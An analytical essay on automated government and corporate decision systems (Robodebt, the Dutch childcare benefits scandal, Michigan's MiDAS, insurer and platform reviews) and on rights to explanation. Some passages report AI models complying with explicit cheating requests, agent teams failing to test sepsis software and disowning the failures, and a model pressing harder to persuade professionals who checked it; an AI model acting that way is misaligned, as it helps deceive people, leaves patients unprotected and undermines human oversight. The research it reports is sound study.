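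Officials had repeated legal warnings. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Ministers received a briefing in February 2015 that said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials gave him a newer legal opinion that supported averaging. They dismissed the 2014 advice by falsely claiming that the plan had changed since. The Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The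 department also kept averaging after tribunal members rejected the method in individual cases. The government stopped raising debts solely on this basis in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt.

By then the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and said a "stuff up" is usually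 a likelier explanation than a conspiracy.

The royal commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents. Many of those it made public had not been available to the claimants' lawyers in 2021, and they led to a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement that provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The new settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative or partner died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and individually assessed payments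 to begin in mid-2028.

Few individuals have answered for this. The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the plan's development and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions that witnesses had made to the agency's investigators.

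Robodebt looked like a decision that nobody had made partly because officials had hidden what they knew. They gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 advice, he relied on it, and ministers relied on him. Investigators were able to establish who had misled whom once they had the documents.

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. Anyone who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it, and a court could declare it unlawful in a sentence. The commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until people changed them.

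A model trained on past debts might have made fewer mistakes, for example by learning not to target people with irregular work. But its mistakes could have varied from person to person, leaving no single rule for a court to strike down. Officials would also have had a better excuse. The new claim depended on showing that they knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to that, which Beach describes as hard to establish. An official who approves averaging knows what the computer will do with someone's income, but one who buys a complex model may honestly not know, so lawyers would have to argue about whether the official should have asked.

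### What a human signature is worth

Institutions often respond to these worries by having a person approve each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and have trouble telling the two apart. Requiring their approval can then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting blame to the reviewer. Green would require an agency to show that human oversight works for a particular system before using that system.

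The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of weak review. Its software checked whether each test or treatment was on a list the company considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis, and flagged mismatches for a doctor to refuse. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill for that treatment.

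Reviewers can still miss mistakes when they have more time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

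Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

The AI may also argue back. A note from Harvard's D3 research institute describes a study, *Persuasion Bombing*, in which a model tried harder to persuade professionals when they tried to check its answers.

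Reviewers are sometimes useful. In the Texas part of Medicare's WISeR pilot, physicians approved many requests that had not passed at first. A reviewer with relevant expertise, enough time and evidence that the software didn't use may well correct its mistakes. A signature alone doesn't show whether the reviewer had any of these. An institution could test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

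### Choosing not to know

Reviewers may also prefer not to learn the reasons for a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), 2,512 online participants (Recruiting News Network, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) acted as loan officers and helped decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Under the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), they could approve one or two applicants. Before deciding, they chose whether to see an AI's prediction of who would default and whether to see an explanation of that prediction.

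Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others got $1 if the borrower repaid, so they had the same interest as the lender. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the second group asked for the prediction more often but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The summary also gives this as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 54% of the second group avoided the explanation, compared with about 45% of the first.

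The explanation could be inconvenient because it might reveal that the AI had marked an applicant down for race or gender. When participants saw that it had, they became 7.4 points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Participants avoided the explanation less when it covered only financial facts or when the researchers hid the applicants' demographics. This suggests that they wanted to follow a profitable recommendation without finding out that it was discriminatory.

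When Chan let third parties penalise participants who had followed biased recommendations, the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to know. But people did not always avoid explanations for strategic reasons. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them predict repayment, and a short tutorial raised the amount they would pay for explanations by 23.7%.

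The bonuses were tiny and the participants were not professional lenders. A real loan officer could lose a job over a bad loan or a discrimination complaint, and those two fears push the officer in opposite directions. Still, the manager who set the cut-off for the car loan has much the same incentive as Chan's second group, because the score helps the manager make money, while the reasons behind it might oblige the manager to act.

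Giving instructions to AI can make dishonesty easier too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% of those who reported it themselves were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about three quarters were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it, but no more than 16% were if they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

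A vague goal let participants profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. When participants explicitly asked for cheating, the machines complied more often than human assistants did. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied fully with 93% of such requests, compared with 42% for human assistants. Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

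The die-roll experiment suggests that people are more willing to seek a dishonest gain when they can leave the details to a machine. Reporting a die roll is very different from refusing someone medical care, but managers can give instructions in a similar way. An insurance executive who would never tell a doctor to turn away a sick patient might ask a vendor to cut spending on nursing homes by 10%. If the vendor's software then denies care to sick patients, the executive can say that nobody asked for those denials.

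### When the colleagues are software too

Some organisations now divide a task among several AI agents, programs that work with little supervision. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether responsibility also becomes diffuse in these teams. They asked Anthropic's Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

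The instructions conflicted. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, this would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

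Software built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points for each of two other models, and 5 points or less for the two least capable.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Some agents in teams treated the failure as outside their assignment.

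Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, worked much better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average across the models, roughly to the level of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable.

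The safety lead had an explicit duty, a reason to look at the whole system, and the power to change other agents' work, all of which the other programmers lacked. The experiment can't show which mattered most, but an explicit duty without the other two would probably have achieved little. When the agents built a news recommender that had to trade popularity against misinformation, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. All the models came from one company, and the experiment doesn't show that human teams would react the same way. Still, an institution that replaces a department with a team of agents can't assume that safety tests of a single agent will apply to the team.

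### What a log has to contain

One advantage of software over the loan officer of 1985, who could refuse a customer without leaving any trace of the reason, is that it can keep a record of each decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make unfair decisions easier to detect than human ones, if the law requires institutions to keep the right records. The Cigna and Robodebt cases support this. Reporters could calculate the 1.2-second figure because Cigna's system had recorded the reviews, and the Australian government could identify the people it owed refunds because it had a record of each debt.

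For the car loan, a useful log would contain the data as they stood on the day of the refusal, the version of the model, the score and the cut-off. It would name the manager who approved the cut-off and record what the loan officer saw, how long the officer spent on the case and whether the officer could have overridden the score. The bank would have to keep the log and a working copy of the model at least until the deadline for complaints had passed, and its contract with the vendor would have to allow an outside investigator to examine both. Someone would also need to protect the log from later changes and limit who can read it, since it would hold a lot of private information.

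An incomplete log can make Elish's problem worse. If it records the loan officer's click but not the targets that managers set, an investigator will find the officer first. Robodebt's calculations were easy to reconstruct, but they could not show who had misled the Ombudsman. Investigators needed records of legal advice, internal correspondence and testimony to establish that.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore made recommendations about both kinds of record. It recommended that the government open the rules and algorithms of automated systems to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. It also called for standards on documenting important decisions, and for the departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging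 had helped a tribunal member to reject it, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of these failures. An auditor with perfect logs could have told ministers in 2015 that averaging would produce false debts, but their departments' lawyers had already warned that it might, and the scheme went ahead because it promised to save money.

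## What happens when people try to appeal?

Legal advice hadn't stopped Robodebt, so the people who got the debts had to fight them one at a time. The usual way to do that is an appeal, which lets a person contest a decision without waiting for an inquiry. Institutions often point to appeals when critics complain that their software makes mistakes.

For an appeal to work, the person has to learn that there was a decision, find out the grounds for it and meet the deadline. They then have to reach someone who has the authority to change the result and will look at the case afresh. Opacity can hinder each of these steps. A jobseeker whom software ranks 400th may never learn that she was ranked. The woman whose car loan the bank refused knew about the refusal, but she could miss a deadline while trying to find out the grounds. Complaints staff could take her letter but couldn't change the score.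 Even a manager who could change it might only confirm that the software had applied its formula correctly, without noticing that the missed payment it counted was someone else's.

Moderate losses at each step add up. If 70% of the people with a good case who reached each of these five obstacles got past it, only 17% would have their decision reviewed again (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In the institution's records, most of the others would appear to have accepted the decision.

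### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents usually knew that something had happened, because their money stopped. Their trouble began when they asked why.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In the early years, it sometimes didn't check whether they were entitled to it until five years later. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the law behind the allowance had no hardship clause because the cabinet thought the authority should run like a machine and that exceptions would slow it down.

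From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model", trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to choose which applications its staff should check. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher risk scores. The country's data protection regulator later found this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who received a high-scoring file could not see what had raised the score. The authority suspended the parents' payments and asked them for more evidence. When they asked which document was missing or which fact was wrong, it consistently refused to tell them.

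The model was only one way that parents came under suspicion. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the authority kept treating the parents as suspects after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. The inquiry's remit did not cover the risk profiles, so the inquiry did not work out how many victims the model had selected.

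Parents who failed a check faced an "all or nothing" rule. Suppose a year of childcare cost €11,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000. The authority could reclaim all €10,000, although the parents had already spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same effect. If officials also decided that the parents had shown malice or gross negligence, they had to repay the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example, whatever their income.

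Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received that label from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current standards, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded a reason, or hadn't told the parents the reason. In 2016, an official memo proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for easier repayment terms.

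DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the childcare benefits scandal, though that figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

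Parents could file an objection with the authority, but it took far too long to answer, and its reviews were not independent of the official who had made the first decision. Parents who then went to court often lost there too. The law did not require the authority's "all or nothing" rule. In 2009 the state's own lawyer had advised the authority that it could reclaim less than the full amount and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading was arguable. The authority chose the strict reading and defended it before the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, which accepted it and did not require the authority to show that its demands were proportionate.

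Officials then cited the court as a reason not to change course. In late 2012 the responsible state secretary, Frans Weekers, wanted parents in one case to pay only the contributions they had missed. After a new ruling that December, his officials told him that full repayment was now the only legal option, and he gave in. The Council of State abandoned its position in October 2019 even though parliament had not changed the law, so the Council could have protected parents years earlier. The inquiry also found that officials had supplied information selectively, including in court files, to get the legal or political result they wanted.

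A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), was harsher on the judges, concluding that administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and ignored them. It also blames parliament and the cabinet, and warns that the same patterns persist.

Better explanations would have helped some parents more than others. A mother who learned that a signature was missing might have supplied it, and the authority was legally required to give her a second chance. But a parent who knew exactly which €100 was unpaid would still have lost the whole allowance, because the court had accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

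The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021. By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had assessed all the applications for compensation, more than 69,000 in total. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 and about €40,400 on average, and total compensation had passed €1.7 billion, according to a document from the Dutch Senate (2026). Members of parliament have since questioned the government about press reports that some people may have received too much.

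Britain's welfare department also uses a risk model to assess almost a million requests a year for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Campaigners told Computer Weekly that the department does not tell claimants how AI affects its decisions. Internal documents they obtained show statistically significant bias in the model. A claimant who waits longer for an advance may not know that a risk score caused the delay.

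### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, many people who had claimed unemployment benefits didn't learn that the state had accused them of fraud until it was too late to appeal. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a system called MiDAS make fraud findings automatically. MiDAS followed fixed rules that the agency had written, so it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

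When a claim didn't match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was found to have committed fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling that summarises the plaintiffs' allegations, reproduces the questionnaire, which asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One possible answer was "I needed the money". Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had denied any intent.

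Fraud depends on intent, but MiDAS could not assess it. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, in its case over a quarter, which could lead to a finding of fraud. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations and to make the accusation clear on the form. The agency's new form did not state the facts behind the accusation or warn people that not responding would count against them.

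After a finding, people received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a demand for the overpayment and a penalty of up to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. The notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. If nobody appealed or paid, MiDAS tried to collect from the person's tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

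The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS examined claims up to six years old and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. They also alleged, citing the state auditor, that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its help line. The queue of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

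Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, had collected benefits for less than six months in 2013. In May 2014 a questionnaire appeared in her online account, and she got an email asking her to check it, but she didn't respond. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and knew she might owe something, but she learned the full amount only when she checked her credit report. She had been careless, but she had little reason to expect such a large penalty from an email about an account she no longer needed.

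The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later held that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. By then the state had passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and it had agreed in another lawsuit to review its old cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which the person had never appealed.

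| Who made the finding | Cases without an appeal | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, about 70% of these findings were wrong. Investigators seem to have prevented some mistakes, though the cases that reached them may already have been different. The 85% measures wrongful accusations of fraud, not wrong payments. The agency said that most people in the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim batch of 14,454 cases, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

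Some sources report higher figures. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 93%, based on an early review of some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a 92% "error rate", but that figure covers only appealed cases, in which 8% of fraud findings were upheld.

Redress was slow and limited. About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). People could join only if the state had first taken money from them on or after 9 March 2015, because the others had missed the deadline for suing (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). In Cahoo's separate case, the agency's supervisors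 won in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law (Justia summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### What Medicare's appeal figures can show

Michigan's review is valuable because most statistics on appeals cover only people who appealed. This makes the figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, easy to misread.

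In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for approval of treatment and fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation.

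It would be a mistake to conclude that four out of five refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they contest are not a random sample. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one confirmed a good decision, the share of all refusals that were wrong would be

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of refusals that people appealed, r is the share of appeals that succeeded, and u is the share of the other refusals that were wrong. The first part comes to 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%. Nobody knows u. If none of the other refusals was wrong, the error rate would be 9%. If a fifth were wrong, it would be 27%. It would reach 81% only if people who didn't appeal had cases just as good as those who did. (The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit made this assumption about that tool.)

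In Michigan, u was about 70%, so a failure to appeal is poor evidence that a decision was right. Medicare insurers may not do as badly. Some of the refusals they overturned may have been reasonable at the time, because the doctor had left out a document and supplied it later. Appeals succeed much less often in Original Medicare, where 28.7% of first-level appeals led to a reversal in 2022.

The low appeal rate is still a bad sign, because someone who knew that four out of five appeals succeed would usually think it worth appealing for a treatment their doctor had ordered. Some people probably didn't know they could appeal, didn't understand the refusal or were too ill to deal with it. Others had good reasons not to appeal, perhaps because their doctor chose another treatment or agreed that the first wasn't necessary. Insurers have little reason to make appealing easier, because about 91%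 of their refusals stood even though they lost most appeals.

Appeal rates and outcomes vary widely between insurers. Kaiser Foundation members appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, while CVS Health members appealed 19.9%. Centene overturned 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed, which suggests that many of its first decisions were hasty or based on incomplete files. The data don't show which treatments insurers refused or whether software had recommended the refusal, so nobody can use them to compare AI with human reviewers. Medicare's administrators began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each service, but those figures would not show the role of AI either.

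### When a platform closes an account

Medicare patients have a legal right to appeal, but when a platform closes a driver's or seller's account, that person can often get only the review the company chooses to offer. This is especially true in the United States, where most people who work through apps are contractors.

Some European drivers have got further by using data-protection law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers, most of them British, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. Later that year a Dutch court told the company to pay €584,000 because it had not fully complied. Even with the support of a union and a campaign group, the drivers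 needed years of litigation to find out what they had to rebut.

An appeal can also fail when the person knows the accusation and has strong evidence against it. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He explained the infection in his appeal, but Google refused to restore the account. The police investigated and found no crime, but the officer couldn't reach the father to tell him because he had lost his Google email address and phone number. When the father sent Google the police report, the company still refused to restore his account.

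More recent cases suggest this was not an isolated event. In 2025, the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. Meta, Instagram's owner, restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. The journalists had reached someone with authority when users could not do so through the company's own appeal form, but few people can get a journalist to take up their case.

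Platforms have good reasons to act quickly, because they remove enormous numbers of fake accounts and delay in a real case of child abuse could be terrible. But they can suspend an account first and review it properly afterwards. They could offer this review to people who have used an account for years, or who earn their living through it, without offering it to every spammer.

### Appeals that AI helps to write

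The same technology can make appeals much easier to write. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, tells American patients that if insurers use AI to refuse care, patients can use it to fight back. A patient can give a chatbot the refusal letter and ask what it means, what the deadline is and what evidence would answer the refusal. Among more specialised services, Fight Health Insurance is free and drafts an appeal from the refusal letter and the patient's answers to some questions. Claimable charges a fee and combines the patient's history with medical research and the insurer's own coverage rules.

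Claimable has reported that more than 80% of its appeals succeed, but so did 80.7% of all Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Claimable's customers have many kinds of insurance and it accepts only certain treatments. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of the people with similar refusals and compare how many in each half get the treatment. The main benefit may well be that more people appeal, which a success rate among appeals doesn't measure.

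Appeals written with AI can contain invented sources. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A patient who cites a made-up medical study could lose a good case, and is less able than a lawyer to spot the error.

AI helps most when a person has received a decision but can't understand it. A chatbot could have told people in Michigan that they could still appeal late, but only if they had known there was something to ask about. It could have written letters for Dutch parents, but that wouldn't have revealed which document was missing. The father in San Francisco didn't need help explaining himself.

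If many more people appeal, institutions will have to respond. Doubling the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, for example, would give insurers about 470,000 more appeals a year. They could hire more reviewers, use software to answer appeal letters written by software, or refuse fewer requests in the first place, which would be best for patients.

In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency planned to use AI to help clear a backlog of appeals. Under a contract with Google, the AI would read the transcript of an appeal hearing and draft a decision for a human referee to check. Officials expected this to cut the work from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases, and promised that a human would review every decision before it went out.

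A faster answer matters a lot to someone with no income. But mistakes in the first decision are most likely to surface during the hours a referee spends on an appeal, and a referee who spends five minutes on a finished draft may not look at the case afresh. Nevada could test this by having referees decide a random sample of appeals without the draft and comparing how often claimants win with and without it.

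## Is a person wronged by an unexplained decision even when it is correct?

People appeal to get mistakes corrected, so an appeal does little for someone who was correctly refused. Suppose a roofer with a damaged spine asks his health insurer to pay for an operation to fuse two vertebrae. His policy covers only treatment that is likely to work. The insurer's software predicts that the operation would fail, and the insurer sends him a refusal letter, giving as its only reason that the treatment is "not medically necessary".

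Suppose also that the software is right. The roofer smokes, which makes it harder for the bones to grow together, and the operation would have left him in as much pain as before. Nobody has told him that if he stopped smoking for six months, the operation would probably work and the insurer would pay for it.

The insurer has kept to its contract and saved him from a useless operation. Some philosophers think it has still wronged him, by taking away some of his control over his life or by failing to show him respect. Others think that a correct result gives him little reason to complain, or that providing the explanation he wants would sacrifice too much accuracy.

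### The loss of control

Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects everyone who works for a government. It picks better candidates than any person or other program could. It treats applicants fairly, the public trusts it, and anyone it rejects can ask for a review that doesn't use AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to study abroad or aim for higher grades, or how much family life or sitar practice to give up for either.

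The review doesn't help this student, who has nothing to appeal yet. Vaassen concludes that an opaque system, even one that is reliable, fair and open to challenge, can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

The roofer is in a similar position. He may sell his business, or borrow money for a private operation that would fail. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for a result when they don't know how to affect it. If the roofer still can't work next year, it would be unfair to say he brought this on himself, because he never knew that smoking was keeping him from getting the operation.

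An obvious objection is that nobody stopped the roofer from giving up cigarettes, so he was free even though he was ignorant. Vaassen doesn't settle whether the roofer's loss fits every standard definition of autonomy. The philosopher John Christman, for example, allows that people can be autonomous while acting on false beliefs, unless a manipulator has misled them. This exception only partly supports Vaassen's view, since an insurer that says very little hasn't misled anyone. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, suggests that anyone who dislikes the word "autonomy" here can talk about pursuing goals instead, which wouldn't change what the roofer lost.

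The argument is weaker when a person can't change the deciding fact. If the operation would fail because of an old injury, knowing about the injury wouldn't help the roofer get approved. Taylor argues that someone refused insurance because of an existing illness can still use the reason, by looking for other insurance or voting to change the health system. Similarly, the roofer could stop hoping for surgery and retrain, but he would gain less than from learning about the cigarettes.

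Vaassen defends transparency here only as a means to autonomy and accepts that other goals can outweigh it. For example, if a degree from an expensive private university helped people get government jobs, publishing that fact might mainly help those who could afford the degree.

### From an interest to a right

An explanation would clearly benefit the roofer, but that alone doesn't give him a right to one, because a right restricts what the insurer may do. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on a decision-maker's discretion. To justify such a limit, Vredenburgh has to show that it protects a weighty and widely shared interest, that something regularly threatens this interest, and that the limit protects it better than the alternatives. The burden the limit imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected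 could reasonably reject it.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy because of how large institutions work. People near the top make rules for everyone else and enforce them with penalties, while knowledge of the rules and of individual cases is spread among the staff. People lower down therefore need to be able to influence the rules, follow them, and object when an official misapplies them.

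But hierarchies also accomplish a lot, and requiring all of them to provide explanations would be expensive. Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that people can't realistically avoid because those institutions have coercive power or distribute goods that matter to justice, such as access to credit. Under this argument, a golf club doesn't owe a rejected applicant an explanation, however hurtful the rejection. A health insurer probably owes the roofer one, because he can't manage without medical cover and another insurer might turn him away or use similar software.

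The power and complexity of institutions make it important for people to understand decisions about them, but also make it harder, because a powerful institution can withhold its reasons and a complex one is hard to understand. Software adds new ways to leave people without an explanation. For example, some platforms automatically remove workers whose ratings fall too low.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfair treatment is not enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known what the score meant. To see what was wrong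 with the test, they would have needed to know why the employer thought it was relevant to the job.

Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to give two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation states the rule and what generally helps people to satisfy it. The roofer's insurer might write that it pays for spinal fusion when the chance of success is at least 60%, and that patients who stop smoking for six months do much better. A normative explanation gives the main reasons for the rule and for applying it in this case. The insurer might say that a failed fusion often leads to a second operation, and that the roofer's records show he smokes. He can then object if the records are wrong.

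Cost is the hardest part of the argument. A short general explanation may be useless to its recipient, while one tailored to each person's circumstances could be prohibitively expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. Caseworkers in welfare offices have long done this. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. The cost also seems bearable because American law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusals.

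How much an institution must explain depends on what it is deciding. Employers can give fairly abstract explanations as long as all applicants are equally able to use them. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out any procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to meet its rules. Medical cover that someone has paid for looks like an entitlement. If so, the roofer's insurer could not use software whose rules nobody can state, even if it predicted better than any alternative.

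### Respect for the person

A dying patient may have no plans left to make, so if her insurer correctly refuses to pay for a last treatment, she may have no practical use for the reason. Many people would still think she deserves to be told it. Arguments from dignity are meant to explain why.

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw developed such an argument for administrative law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The court weighed what he stood to lose, how many mistakes an earlier hearing would prevent, and what such hearings would cost. Mashaw objected that this calculation leaves out how a procedure treats the person. In a 1981 article on what he called a dignitary theory of due process, and in later work, he argued that procedures matter for people's self-respect as well as for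 accuracy. In his view, an official who uses power over people without giving reasons treats them as objects to manage rather than as people who can think and respond, even when the decision is correct.

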